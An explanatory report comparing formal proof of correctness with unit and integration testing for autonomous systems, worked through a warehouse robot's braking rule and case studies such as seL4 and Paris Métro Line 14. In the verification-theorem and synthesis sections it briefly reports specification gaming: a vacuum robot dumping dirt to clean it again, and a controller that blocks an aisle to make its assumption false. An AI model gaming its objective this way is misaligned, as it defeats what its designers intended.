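# Provably correct design versus unit testing for autonomous systems

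## What is the difference between proving a design and testing the finished system?

Provably correct design and software testing are two ways to gain confidence that an autonomous system will behave as its makers intend. An autonomous system is a machine or program that perceives its surroundings and chooses its own actions, such as a delivery drone, a self-driving car or an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer. In provably correct design, engineers develop the system together with a mathematical proof that it meets a written specification. In testing, they run the system, or parts of it, on chosen inputs and examine the results. Much of the disagreement over the two methods is about how much assurance each gives when the system acts in a world that nobody has fully described.

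A warehouse robot is driving along an aisle at speed v = 2 m/s towards a pallet at distance d. Its brakes can slow it at b = 2 m/s², and its motor can accelerate it at up to A = 1 m/s². Once every control cycle of ε = 0.1 seconds, the software reads the distance and chooses to accelerate or brake, and that choice stands until the next cycle. The robot must stop before it reaches the pallet. With the brakes fully on, it needs v²/(2b) = 1 metre to stop. The software has to start braking when the pallet is slightly more than 1 metre away, because up to 0.1 seconds can pass between readings.

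### The vocabulary

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, note that specifications typically contain both safety and liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as an aircraft's control system being in take-off mode and landing mode at once. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the aircraft reaching cruising altitude. The warehouse robot's safety property is that d stays above zero. A robot that never leaves its charging point satisfies this property, so the specification also needs a liveness property, such as that every load eventually arrives.

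*Verification* checks whether a system meets its specification, and *validation* checks whether the specification describes what people need. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) phrase these as two questions in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*: "Did I build the system right?" and "Did I build the right system?" A robot that meets its specification but parks across a fire exit passes verification and fails validation.

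Specialists in formal proof often use "verification" for proof alone, while software engineers use it more widely to include testing. The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, the IEEE Computer Society's guide to software engineering, distinguishes testing for verification, which compares behaviour with a specification, from testing for validation, which compares it with what users need. The same run of the robot can serve either purpose.

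A system is *correct by construction* if the way it was built ensures that it meets its specification. Either engineers developed it together with a proof, or a tool generated it from the specification. *Correctness-by-Construction and Post-hoc Verification* (ter Beek, Hähnle and Schaefer, 2016) describes the method as stepwise refinement, in which the developer makes the specification more concrete one step at a time until it is code. Tests are then needed only to confirm that the process worked. There can still be bugs in libraries, compilers or hardware that the proof does not cover. Everything that a proof assumes to be correct in this way is called its *trusted base*.

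The alternative is a *proof of finished code*, a formal proof about a program originally written without one. Researchers usually call this post-hoc verification.

A *unit test* runs one component on a chosen input and compares the output with the correct one. A test of the robot's braking-distance function might supply v = 2 and b = 2 and check that the result is 1. An *integration test* runs several components together to find faults in how they interact. If the distance sensor reports centimetres and the brake controller reads the number as metres, each can pass its own unit tests, but the robot will still drive into the pallet.

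Every test needs a *test oracle*, which decides whether the result is right. The oracle can be a person, a formal specification, an older version of the program or a simple check that nothing crashed. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden's 1978 work and defines an oracle as a partial function from a sequence of stimuli and observations to true or false. "Partial" means that the oracle returns no verdict for some tests.

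Barr and colleagues also define a sound oracle as one that accepts only correct behaviour, and a complete oracle as one that accepts all correct behaviour. An oracle that passes the robot whenever its software has not crashed is unsound, because it will pass a run in which the robot hits the pallet. An oracle that requires a stopping distance of exactly 1 metre is incomplete, because it will fail a robot that stops safely in 0.98 metres. Where nobody has written a specification or an automatic check, a person has to judge each result by hand, which they regard as a significant bottleneck in automating tests. Testers therefore still have to state what the system should do, but they can do so one expected result at a time.

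### Kind of evidence and timing

The contrast between proving a design and testing a finished system conflates the kind of evidence people gather with when they gather it.

A proof about the robot covers every case its assumptions permit, including distances and sequences of decisions that nobody thought of, while a test covers only the run that took place. The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* describes testing as using a finite set of cases from a usually infinite range, and repeats the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but never their absence.

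Very small components are an exception because testers can try every input. If a function's output depends only on two 16-bit sensor readings, there are about 4.3 billion combinations. A computer running a million tests a second can check them all in 72 minutes, and with a sound oracle the result is as good as a proof about that function. If the output also depends on the previous two readings, the same computer needs about 585,000 years. Testing every input soon becomes impractical for components with memory, so testers have to go back to sampling.

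A proof can be developed alongside a program or after the code is finished. *Comparing Correctness-by-Construction with Post-Hoc Verification* (Runge, Thüm and colleagues, 2020) notes that both methods start from the same kind of specification and aim for a program that satisfies it. In the study, ten students each wrote and tried to verify two algorithms of under ten lines, one with a tool for each method. With the tool for proving finished programs, eight of the ten programs were correct, but the students managed to prove only two. With the stepwise construction tool, four were correct, and three of those had proofs.

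Students using the finished-program tool struggled most with the loop invariant, a condition that must hold before a loop starts and after every pass through it. Their invariants were wrong or too weak even where their code was fine. Ten students are too few to settle which method is better, but the gap between eight and two illustrates that a program can be correct even if nobody is able to prove it.

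Proof can come even later. In one project that ter Beek and colleagues introduce, an app's supplier ships a proof with the app, and the receiving platform checks it at deployment. Some robots even generate their plans from a specification while they are moving. The research literature does not always separate when a system is checked from what kind of evidence the check provides. For example, ter Beek and colleagues classify both testing and mathematical proof as post-hoc verification, because both can happen after the code is written.

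The table gives the usual arrangement. Its last row is the *runtime monitor*, a program that checks a running system against a specification.

| Method | Kind of evidence | Usual timing | What a good result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-by-construction design | Proof about all permitted cases | During design | The design meets its specification wherever the assumptions hold |
| Proof of finished code | Proof about all permitted cases | Once the code exists, normally before release | The code meets its specification wherever the assumptions hold |
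| Unit and integration tests | A sample of runs | From the first finished component up to release, and again before each update | The system gave the expected results on those runs |
| Runtime monitor | The run now under way | In operation | The system has kept to the monitored conditions so far |

Kress-Gazit and colleagues rank a similar set of methods from most to least exhaustive: automatic generation from a specification, formal verification at design time, runtime monitoring, and testing. Each method takes less computation than the one before it. The less exhaustive methods also tend to be more realistic, since the most exhaustive ones need the most simplified model of the robot and its surroundings, while testers can work with something close to the real machine. The researchers conclude that no single technique is enough in practice.

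Proof and unit testing both normally take place before a system is released. People sometimes assume that unit tests come after deployment because they come after a component is built. Developers usually test a component on its own, then in combination with others, then as part of the whole system, and the customer's acceptance tests follow before the system goes into service. When developers later change the software, they repeat earlier tests to check that the change has broken nothing, and the *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* places this regression testing before deployment too. Some testing, called online testing, does take place in the real environment, but evidence gathered after release comes mostly from monitors and records of what went wrong.

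### How the contrast entered AI safety

The article by Russell and colleagues grew out of a 2015 conference on the future of AI and formed the basis of an open letter that collected more than 8,000 signatures. It lists verification first among four areas of research on robust AI, ahead of validity, security and control. Russell and colleagues had reason for optimism about verification, because researchers had already checked seL4, a complete operating-system kernel, against a formal specification, and DARPA, the US defence research agency, was funding a programme to build high-assurance software using formal methods. They hoped that engineers could run AI systems on software verified in this way, and could also prove properties of the AI designs themselves by combining guarantees about separate modules into guarantees about the whole system.

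Proving a robot's design correct is harder than proving ordinary software correct. Ordinary software is proved correct relative to a fixed and known model of the machine it runs on, but a robot's designer knows only part of the environment it will work in. One way around this is to prove that the system acts correctly given the knowledge it has, which spares the designer from modelling the real world. For the warehouse robot, that would mean proving that it brakes in time according to its sensor readings, even if those readings are wrong. Systems that rewrite themselves are harder still, because Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that a powerful formal system cannot straightforwardly be used to prove that a similar system is reliable.

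A longer companion text, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, shares whole paragraphs with the article. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with risks from powerful technologies, posted it on its website in January 2016. Unlike the article's discussion of verification, the survey concedes that software engineering methods and standards may be a better way than formal proof to gain high confidence in large, complex AI systems. It also concedes that proof may be best in the long run but too expensive for the teams closest to building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, when they need it.

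This was not an endorsement of unit testing, though. The survey also lists the bugs that would be most dangerous in that case, and ordinary tests are bad at finding most of them. Some appear only after a system has run at a large scale for a long time, such as a counter overflow. Others appear only on different hardware, disappear when a programmer tries to observe them, or depend on the order in which parallel processes run. The survey suggests engineering remedies, such as programming languages that raise an error on overflow by default and better quality control for popular machine-learning libraries.

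In the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), a map of the field, Richard Mallah describes correct-by-construction software as an approach people use when they want extremely high reliability, as in autopilots. He covers unit tests, integration tests and related tests separately, under "Implementation Testing". Mallah thinks developers should apply all of these tests to AI systems, and that a unit test can catch failures as elaborate as its author can imagine. But he argues that an AI agent can meet too wide a range of situations to test exhaustively or even representatively, so unit testing "cannot be relied on to provide assurance for AI agents".

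Nearly all software is too large to test exhaustively, so the part of that argument specific to general-purpose agents is that they can't be tested representatively. A tester who knows roughly what a payroll program will face can choose typical and extreme cases and learn a good deal from them. Nobody can say what a typical case is for a general-purpose agent, so passing a thousand tests may be little evidence of how it will handle the next task. Mallah offers this as reasoning and gives no measurements of how often tested agents fail. The same document also warns that proofs are expensive and unwieldy, and that specifications are often wrong.

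### What a verification theorem states

According to Russell and colleagues, theorems proved about an agent have the general form φ ⇒ ψ, meaning that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ.

For the warehouse robot, ψ is the condition that d stays above zero. The *environment assumptions* φ must include everything outside the software that the argument depends on: the pallet stays where it is, the distance reading is right, the brakes deliver 2 m/s², the motor never exceeds 1 m/s², and no more than 0.1 seconds pass between decisions.

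A robot with a valid proof can still fail its owner in two ways. First, the assumption φ may be false. If somebody spills oil, for example, the brakes may deliver 1 m/s² instead of 2, and the robot hits the pallet. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to the oily floor. Second, ψ may be the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues borrow an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It follows this instruction by repeatedly emptying its container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. No proof can rule out this kind of error, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

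A tester on the warehouse floor doesn't need to state how well the brakes grip, because the test uses the real brakes and the real floor. The result holds for that floor on that day. Kress-Gazit and colleagues see an advantage in having to write down the assumptions behind a proof, because doing so exposes the limits of the guarantee and helps engineers plan for an assumption failing.

The robot's list of assumptions, φ, must also include a condition on the robot's starting distance from the pallet. At 2 m/s the robot needs one metre to stop, so if it first detects the pallet at 0.8 metres, no braking rule can prevent a collision.

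## How is a system built so that its correctness is proved?

The warehouse robot can only be safe if its distance to the pallet, d, is at least its stopping distance, v²/(2b), which is the same as v² ≤ 2bd. If this inequality holds at the start and the software can never break it, the robot never drives into the pallet. The inequality is then an invariant of the robot's control cycle, and finding an invariant is much of the work in most correctness proofs.

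Engineers have three main ways to prove a system correct. They can reason directly about the software and the motion it controls, refine an abstract specification into code, or use a tool that generates the controller from the specification.

### Proving the robot's braking rule

The computer scientist André Platzer developed differential dynamic logic for machines whose software controls physical motion. The input is a property to prove and a model of the machine, written as a hybrid program, which mixes software decisions with differential equations. In each cycle, the robot's software either brakes, which sets the acceleration a to −b, or accelerates at A if a test on d and v permits it. The robot then moves according to d′ = −v and v′ = a for any time up to ε, and stops if v reaches zero. The cycle can repeat any number of times.

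The theorem is that if v² ≤ 2bd at the start, then d ≥ 0 after every possible run of this program. A run may end partway through a cycle, so the theorem covers every instant of the journey, including those between sensor readings.

The invariant implies safety because v² is never negative, so v² ≤ 2bd requires d ≥ 0. The remaining step is to show that a single cycle can't break the invariant, whichever choice the software makes.

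When the robot brakes, the quantity 2bd − v² changes at the rate 2b(−v) − 2v(−b), which is zero. If the quantity is at least zero when braking starts, it stays at least zero until the robot stops, so braking is safe. This argument requires only the rates of change, not a formula for the robot's position, so the same technique works for motions whose equations have no closed-form solution.

Now suppose it accelerates for a full cycle. The robot covers a distance s = Aε²/2 + εv and reaches a speed of v + Aε, whose square works out as v² + 2As. The remaining distance is d − s, so the invariant will hold at the end of the cycle if v² + 2As ≤ 2b(d − s). Rearranging gives the test that the software must apply before it accelerates:

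d ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

A shorter cycle or a weaker motor only makes the requirement easier to meet. With v = 2, b = 2, A = 1 and ε = 0.1, the distance s is 0.205 metres and the threshold is 1 + 1.5 × 0.205 = 1.3075 metres.

If the robot is exactly 1.3075 metres away and accelerates, 0.1 seconds later it is travelling at 2.1 m/s and is 1.1025 metres from the pallet. Its stopping distance is now 2.1²/4, which is also 1.1025 metres, so it has to brake at once and comes to rest just touching the pallet. The specification requires d to stay above zero, so engineers would use strict inequalities throughout, and the same proof works.

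The software needs 0.3075 metres beyond the basic stopping distance. The robot covers 0.205 metres of this before the next decision, and its higher speed adds 0.1025 metres to the stopping distance. A programmer could easily forget the added stopping distance and let the robot accelerate whenever d is at least v²/(2b) + εv, or 1.2 metres. Starting from 1.25 metres, that robot hits the pallet at just under 0.5 m/s. The dangerous range, from 1.2 to 1.3075 metres, is about half as wide as the distance the robot covers between readings at this speed. Only about one approach in two therefore includes a reading in that range, so a single test run could easily miss the mistake. A proof of the faulty rule would fail at the acceleration case, which requires an inequality that doesn't hold.

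Once someone has supplied the invariant, the rest of the proof in this example is arithmetic on real numbers, which a computer can decide automatically. The result is a theorem about the model and a test for the software to apply. Someone still has to turn that test into a program.

### Refining a specification into code

The B method extends proof from an abstract model to the code. In the 2007 tutorial *Formal Methods*, Abrial, who created the method, compares its models to the blueprints that other engineers use to reason about a product before building it. Engineers turn a requirements document into an abstract model of the system and its surroundings, made up of variables and events. Each event has a guard, the condition under which it can happen, and an action, which changes the variables. To establish an invariant, engineers prove for each event that if the invariant and the guard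 both hold, the invariant still holds after the action.

They then refine the model in layers, proving that each layer is faithful to the one above. For the robot, the top layer might allow any acceleration that keeps v² ≤ 2bd. The next layer would replace this choice with the 1.3075-metre rule. A lower layer would replace real numbers with whole millimetres, and the engineers would have to prove that the rounding is harmless. A threshold of 1,308 millimetres passes, but 1,307 is half a millimetre too short. The final layer is concrete enough for a tool to translate into an ordinary programming language.

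The engineers who verified the seL4 operating-system kernel also used refinement, which Klein (2009) defines precisely. A relation R links each state of the detailed model to a matching state of the abstract model. The detailed model refines the abstract one if, for every step it can take, the abstract model has a corresponding step that ends in a state still linked by R. The detailed model can then do only what the abstract one can, so engineers can prove many properties of the simpler abstract model and know that they also hold for the code.

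Refinement takes a lot of skilled labour. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) reviews 25 years of using B at ClearSy, the company that develops B's main tool. In a project with the chip maker STMicroelectronics, ClearSy refined specifications into hardware designs that passed the product's test benches. But the work took up ClearSy's best people, one model needed 190 iterations before it was stable, and the technique never found a market.

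### Paris Métro Line 14

The best-known product of the B method is the software that controls the driverless trains on Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in October 1998. The operator, RATP, already had reason to trust formal modelling. Before an earlier system went into service in 1989, engineers modelled its existing code in a formal notation and found about 20 unsafe scenarios, according to *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017).

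For Line 14, the developers used B from the start on the safety-critical parts, which control how trains run and stop and when doors open. Abrial puts these at about a third of the software. Engineers wrote 115,000 lines of B, from which tools generated 86,000 lines of code in the language Ada. (Bonvoisin's figure for the Ada is 150,000, probably because it includes blank lines and comments.) A tool completed 91.9% of the project's 27,800 proofs automatically, and people had to guide the rest. Abrial puts that work at 7.1 person-months, assuming 15 proofs a day. This figure leaves out the time spent writing the models, so it understates the total effort the method required.

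The developers ran no unit tests on this software and relied instead on the proofs and on tests of the whole system, all of which succeeded. Lecomte and colleagues report that nobody found a bug in the proved software after the proofs were complete, either in those tests or in more than 20 years of daily operation. Although they work for the tool's developer, and a record of no known bugs depends partly on how hard people looked, this is still a strong result for software without unit tests.

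*Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) describes how the developers supplemented proof in B with a "Vital Coded Processor", a technique that adds check codes to data so that the system can detect hardware errors while the program runs. The problem also suited the method, because each safety-critical program is a single task that repeats every 350 milliseconds without interruption, and the engineers know the railway's layout in advance.

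The developers reused the approach for the driverless shuttle at Paris's Roissy airport. That project had nearly twice as much generated code, but people had to guide only 3.3% of the proofs, which Abrial calculates took 4.6 person-months. Much of the difference came from a tool that automated part of the refinement.

### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so one bug in it can compromise every other program. seL4 is a small kernel of about 10,000 lines. Its developers wrote a prototype in the language Haskell, which they could translate automatically into Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs. They then rewrote the kernel by hand in C for speed. They proved that the prototype's design refines an abstract specification and that the C code refines the design. seL4 therefore combines the two kinds of proof this report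 distinguishes, because the design was developed together with its proof, while the C code was proved after it was written.

The result is a theorem that the C code does only what the specification allows. The kernel therefore never crashes, never follows an invalid pointer and never gets stuck in an endless loop, whatever programs run on top of it. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) also prove that the specification enforces access control and can stop one program from learning another's secrets, and that the compiled binary matches the C code. All of this still depends on the unproved assumption that the hardware, the code that starts the kernel, the handwritten assembly code and the management of the processor's caches are correct.

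They also give unusually detailed figures for the effort:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Specifications and correctness proof for seL4 itself | 11.5 |
| Security proofs | 4.1 |
| Proof about the compiled binary | 2 |

The correctness proof, including the tools, took roughly nine times as much effort as the kernel. Klein and colleagues estimate that a team doing the same for a new kernel would need 6 person-years for the proof, because the tools now exist. They put the cost of the kernel and its correctness proof at $362 per line of code, compared with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a lower level of security certification. The 2009 paper gave that rule of thumb as $10,000, so the comparison is rough.

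By the time the proof of the C code began in earnest, student projects and work on adapting the kernel to another processor had uncovered 16 defects. The proof uncovered another 144. Code that people were already using therefore contained far more faults than they had noticed. These counts are not a fair comparison of proof and testing, because nobody had run a systematic test campaign.

Proofs also need maintenance. Klein and colleagues report that small optimisations took about a day to write and two or three days to verify. The team reruns all the proofs automatically after each change, much as other developers rerun their tests. The seL4 Foundation has since announced a completed confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, but its *Verified Configurations* lists start-up code among the features that none of the verified versions cover.

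### Generating a controller from its specification

In *synthesis*, an algorithm generates the controller. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes the input as a model of the system and a specification. The output is either a control strategy that meets the specification in every execution or evidence that no such strategy exists.

Engineers usually write the specification in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The robot's specification might be "always d > 0, and always eventually a delivery", where "always eventually" means that deliveries never stop for good. The engineers would also need to assume something about the surroundings, such as "always eventually the aisle is clear", because no controller can deliver through a permanently blocked aisle.

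The tool treats the problem as a two-player game. On each turn, the environment picks the sensor readings and the controller picks an action. The controller wins if its behaviour meets the requirements in every infinite sequence of turns that satisfies the assumptions.

For a pure safety requirement, the tool starts with every state in which the robot has not hit the pallet. It deletes each state from which the environment can force the robot out of the set whatever the controller does, and repeats this until no more states can be deleted. Any action that keeps the robot inside the remaining states is safe. With distance and speed divided into small steps, this search would find an approximation of v² ≤ 2bd, the invariant that a person had to think of in the hand proof.

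The search can take an extremely long time. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that the worst-case time for full linear temporal logic, the most common kind, grows doubly exponentially with the length of the specification. If a specification of length 5 took 2³² steps, one of length 6 would take 2⁶⁴, about four billion times as many. Robotics researchers therefore often use a restricted form called GR(1), which limits assumptions and requirements to starting conditions, rules for single steps, and things that must keep happening. The time then grows only polynomially with the number of states. But each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states, so 30 such variables give about a billion states.

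Synthesis can expose a contradiction between requirements before the system is built. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues note that official driving guidance in Singapore advises drivers to leave a metre when passing a parked vehicle and forbids them to cross a double white line. If a car has stopped in a narrow lane beside such a line, an autonomous vehicle can't pass it without breaking one of these rules. A synthesis tool given both rules and a requirement to reach the destination would report that no strategy exists, and people would have to decide which rule takes priority.

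The method can also produce a controller that meets the specification but defeats its purpose. For example, if the robot has to deliver only on the assumption that the aisle keeps clearing, a controller that parks the robot across the aisle forever meets the specification, because the assumption is then false. Engineers have to write assumptions that the controller can't make false.

### Model checking and theorem proving

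Engineers also need to check models and designs that people have written, and the two main ways are model checking and theorem proving. *Formal Methods in Industry*, by ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, describes these as the core techniques from which other formal verification methods derive.

A *model checker* searches the states that a model can reach for one that violates the specification. It runs with little human help once somebody has written the model and the property. If the property fails, the checker outputs a counterexample, a step-by-step run that ends in the violation. For the faulty 1.2-metre rule, the counterexample would be the exact sequence of distances and speeds that leads to the crash.

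The weakness of model checking is that a system can have too many states to search. If the robot's distance can take 10,000 values and its speed 3,000, there are 30 million combinations, which a computer can search easily. Ten such robots have about 6 × 10⁷⁴ combined states. Symbolic model checkers help a great deal by using compact formulas to handle large sets of states at once, but realistic models can still be too big for the available memory.

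*Theorem proving* works by logical deduction. The robot proof holds for every positive value of b, A and ε without listing any states. The seL4 team chose this technique because it isn't limited to particular properties or to a manageable number of states. The drawback is the work people must do to find the invariants and guide the proof, as the 11.5 person-years show.

Most robotics researchers who use formal methods choose model checking. For *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) selected 181 papers from 20,764 search results. The papers were published between 2007 and 2024 and applied formal methods to robots and vehicles. Model checking appears in 130 of them, runtime verification in 24 and theorem proving in 18, while 17 generated plans from a specification and 15 generated controllers. The counts overlap, and 31 papers combined several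 methods. The search terms named the three most common methods, so the survey can't show how common those are relative to methods the search didn't name.

The method used for Line 14 is rare in this literature. Only four papers described the system in a set-based language, the family that includes B, and only three used a dynamic logic like the one in the robot proof. Railway researchers rely less on model checking. Ter Beek and colleagues cite a survey of 328 railway papers, of which 47% used model checking and 19.5% used theorem proving. A railway has a fixed layout and customers who will pay for a long proof. A robotics group checking a new design has good reason to prefer an automatic tool, even if the model has to leave a lot out.

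### Combining guarantees about components

To prove a self-driving car correct, engineers usually divide the proof by component and give each component a *contract*. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (Malhotra, Sharma et al., 2026), a paper on software for medical devices, defines a contract as a statement of what a unit requires from its caller and what it guarantees in return. Engineers prove that each component meets its guarantees whenever its requirements are met. Then they check that the guarantees of the other components, together with the environment assumptions, satisfy those requirements.

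The robot's brake controller assumes that the distance reading never exceeds the true distance. If the sensor's contract guarantees only that the reading is within 5 centimetres of the true distance, it doesn't meet that assumption, and the engineers can see this without building anything. At a reading of 1.3075 metres, the pallet may be only 1.2575 metres away, which is too close to accelerate. The engineers can buy a better sensor, or subtract 5 centimetres from every reading and keep the rest of the proof.

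Contracts need more care when they are circular, meaning that each depends on the other being kept. Suppose two robots share an aisle, and each robot's contract requires it to stay on its own side as long as the other does. If both swerve at once, neither has broken its contract, because the other did not stay on its side. Engineers avoid this by requiring each robot to meet its obligation for one step longer than its assumption about the other holds. If both robots have kept to their sides up to now, both must do so for one more step, and the same argument then applies to the step after that.

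Contracts are hardest to write for interactions that nobody expects. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe an autonomous vehicle with three sensible components. A planner chose the path, a steering controller limited the steering rate at low speed to protect the mechanism, and a safety system braked hard if the vehicle strayed from its path near an obstacle. When the vehicle accelerated from low speed into a tight turn beside a concrete barrier, the steering limit kept it from following the path, and it headed for the barrier. The safety system then slowed it down, which tightened the steering limit further. The vehicle could stutter in the middle of an intersection as a result. Later analysis traced the problem to an unfortunate choice of parameters for the planned paths, not to an inherent flaw in the software design. A contract limiting the planner to turns that the steering could follow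 at the current speed could have prevented this, but only if someone had anticipated the interaction.

Sifakis (2018) writes in *System Design in the Era of IoT* that, despite intensive research, nobody had found an automatic way to infer the properties of a whole system from those of its parts with a reasonable amount of computation. Some requirements are also hard to formalize. For example, one list of skills that a self-driving car needs includes responding to citizens who direct traffic after a crash. Sifakis thinks it may be impossible to break such requirements into formal properties of sensors and software.

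Railway engineers have had some success by formalising the argument for a system's safety instead of modelling the complete system. Lecomte and colleagues found that a formal model of a complete signalling system became enormous and still lacked the detail needed to settle whether the system was safe. For New York's subway line 7 in 2012, they instead worked out why the system is safe and formalised that argument as small models, each a page or two long. The argument covers equipment and operating procedures as well as software. Ordinary engineers who can reason carefully can do the work, which no longer requires the company's best specialists.

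### The HACMS helicopter

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, or HACMS, applied several of these methods to vehicle security between 2012 and 2017. The goal was to stop an attacker who got into one part of a vehicle from taking over the rest. The teams began with a small quadcopter. The software company Galois wrote the quadcopter's autopilot in a language designed to rule out memory errors such as buffer overflows, which attackers commonly exploit. Other engineers modelled how the components were connected and used contracts to reason about the whole design.

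The programme then moved to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Engineers put seL4 on its mission computer and divided the software into compartments, keeping untrusted programs such as the camera software apart from critical ones. The kernel's proofs covered the isolation between compartments, so most of the software inside them needed no proof of its own. This takes much less work than verifying everything, but it only helps with properties that isolation can enforce, and nobody proved that the helicopter would fly well or avoid obstacles.

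Professional attackers then tested the design. They started with control of an untrusted compartment and failed to break out of it. During a flight in 2017, malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the helicopter. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter completed its flight safely, and the safety pilot on board never had to touch the controls.

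## What do unit and integration tests show about an autonomous system?

The attackers who tested the HACMS helicopter targeted a complete aircraft in flight. Developers usually start smaller, by running a single function on a few inputs. For the warehouse robot, a natural first choice is the function that decides whether the robot may accelerate.

### A unit test of the braking rule

The developer first isolates the function from the rest of the software. Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework in which separate programs called nodes exchange messages. One node might publish laser readings while another uses them to estimate the robot's position. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing, reports that ROS's documentation recommends keeping a robot's core logic separate from the code that handles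 messages. The braking rule is then an ordinary function that takes a distance and a speed and returns "accelerate" or "brake".

The developer then chooses the inputs and replaces the function's surroundings with stand-ins. A stand-in for the distance sensor could return 1.5 metres every time, so the result doesn't depend on what is in the aisle. The U.S. Air Force tells developers to use such stand-ins, called stubs or mockups, for databases and network connections too.

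Finally, the developer runs the function and compares the output with the oracle. At 2 m/s the robot may accelerate only if the pallet is at least 1.3075 metres away, so the function should return "brake" at 1.0 metres and "accelerate" at 1.5 metres.

The faulty version of the rule, with a threshold of 1.2 metres, gives the same two answers, so both tests pass. Only a test between 1.2 and 1.3075 metres finds the fault. At 1.25 metres, for instance, the faulty function returns "accelerate" where the oracle requires "brake".

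A standard technique for this is boundary value analysis, which means testing just either side of each threshold. Tests at 1.307 and 1.308 metres would catch the mistake, but the developer has to work out the threshold from the specification. A developer who copies the formula from the code instead will test at 1.199 and 1.201 metres, and the faulty function will pass again. Chur and colleagues found no papers that applied boundary value analysis to robots.

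### Measuring how thorough the tests are

*Statement coverage* is the share of a program's statements that the tests run. *Branch coverage* is the share of the paths out of its decision points that the tests take. The tests at 1.0 and 1.5 metres run every statement of the braking function and take both branches, so they score 100% on both measures even though the fault is still there. Coverage is useful for finding untested code, but a high score is only weak evidence that the code is correct.

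Stricter coverage measures consider the individual conditions within each decision. Suppose the robot accelerates only if the pallet is far enough away and the distance reading is recent. Two tests achieve branch coverage, one with both conditions true and one with the pallet too close. Neither would reveal a broken check on the reading's age. *Modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC, requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself, so it needs a third test with a distant pallet and an old reading. Testing every combination would take four tests here. For a decision with ten conditions, it would take 1,024, while MC/DC can need as few as eleven. The aviation standard DO-178C requires MC/DC for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

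Even MC/DC doesn't catch the wrong threshold, because three tests are enough to satisfy it and all of them pass: 1.0 metres with a recent reading, 1.5 metres with a recent reading, and 1.5 metres with an old one. MC/DC also can't reveal missing code. If the programmer never wrote a check on the reading's age, there is no such condition to cover.

*Mutation testing* more directly measures how well the tests catch errors. A tool makes small changes to the program, one at a time, and reruns the tests on each altered version, called a mutant. If all the tests still pass, the mutant has survived and the tests have a gap. The table shows four mutants of the correct braking rule.

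| Change to the correct rule | Threshold at 2 m/s | Result of the tests at 1.0 and 1.5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate below the threshold and brake above it | 1.3075 m | Caught by both tests |
| Use a cycle of 0.2 seconds instead of 0.1 | 1.63 m | Caught at 1.5 m |
| Leave out the speed gained during a cycle | 1.2 m | Survives |
| Replace "at least" with "more than" | 1.3075 m | Survives |

These tests cover every branch but catch only half the mutants. A third test at 1.25 metres would catch the mutant with the 1.2-metre threshold, which is the programmer's mistake. The last mutant behaves differently from the original only at exactly 1.3075 metres, where it is slightly safer, so a developer might reasonably ignore it.

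Researchers can also apply mutation to models. *Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, a review of 195 studies by Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz, describes a project in which researchers altered formal models of robots, ran a model checker on them, and used the resulting counterexamples as tests.

For a complete robot, developers can also count the kinds of situation they have tried. Suppose they list three floor surfaces, three loads, three lighting levels and three kinds of obstacle, which makes 81 combinations. Nine well-chosen tests can cover every pair of conditions, such as a wet floor with a full load. But for any three of the four features, they cover only a third of the combinations, so they could miss a fault that occurs only when the floor is wet, the load is full and the light is dim. They could also miss a fault caused by something that isn't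 on the list.

### Generating the inputs automatically

The tests at 1.0 and 1.5 metres missed the fault because the person who picked them chose easy cases. In *property-based testing*, the developer instead writes a general rule, and a tool generates many inputs and checks the rule on each one.

The robot's invariant, v² ≤ 2bd, is a good rule to test. The tool picks a distance and speed that satisfy it, calls the braking function, calculates the robot's distance and speed 0.1 seconds later, and checks the inequality again. If the tool tries the faulty function at 1.25 metres, the robot accelerates and ends the cycle 1.045 metres from the pallet at 2.1 m/s. Now v² is 4.41 and 2bd is only 4.18, so the tool reports a failure and the inputs that caused it.

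If the tool draws distances evenly between 1 and 5 metres at a speed of 2 m/s, each draw has a 2.7% chance of landing in the dangerous range, and a hundred draws will find the fault about 93% of the time. A proof would expose it every time, but random testing gives a developer who already has the invariant most of that benefit here for very little work.

Researchers have applied the same idea to whole robots. Chur and colleagues describe a project that exposed navigation failures in an agricultural robot by driving it through randomly generated virtual crop fields. They also describe HAROS, a tool that varies the timing, order and content of messages between ROS nodes and looks for violations of a stated property, such as that the robot never exceeds its speed limit.

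### Testing the components together

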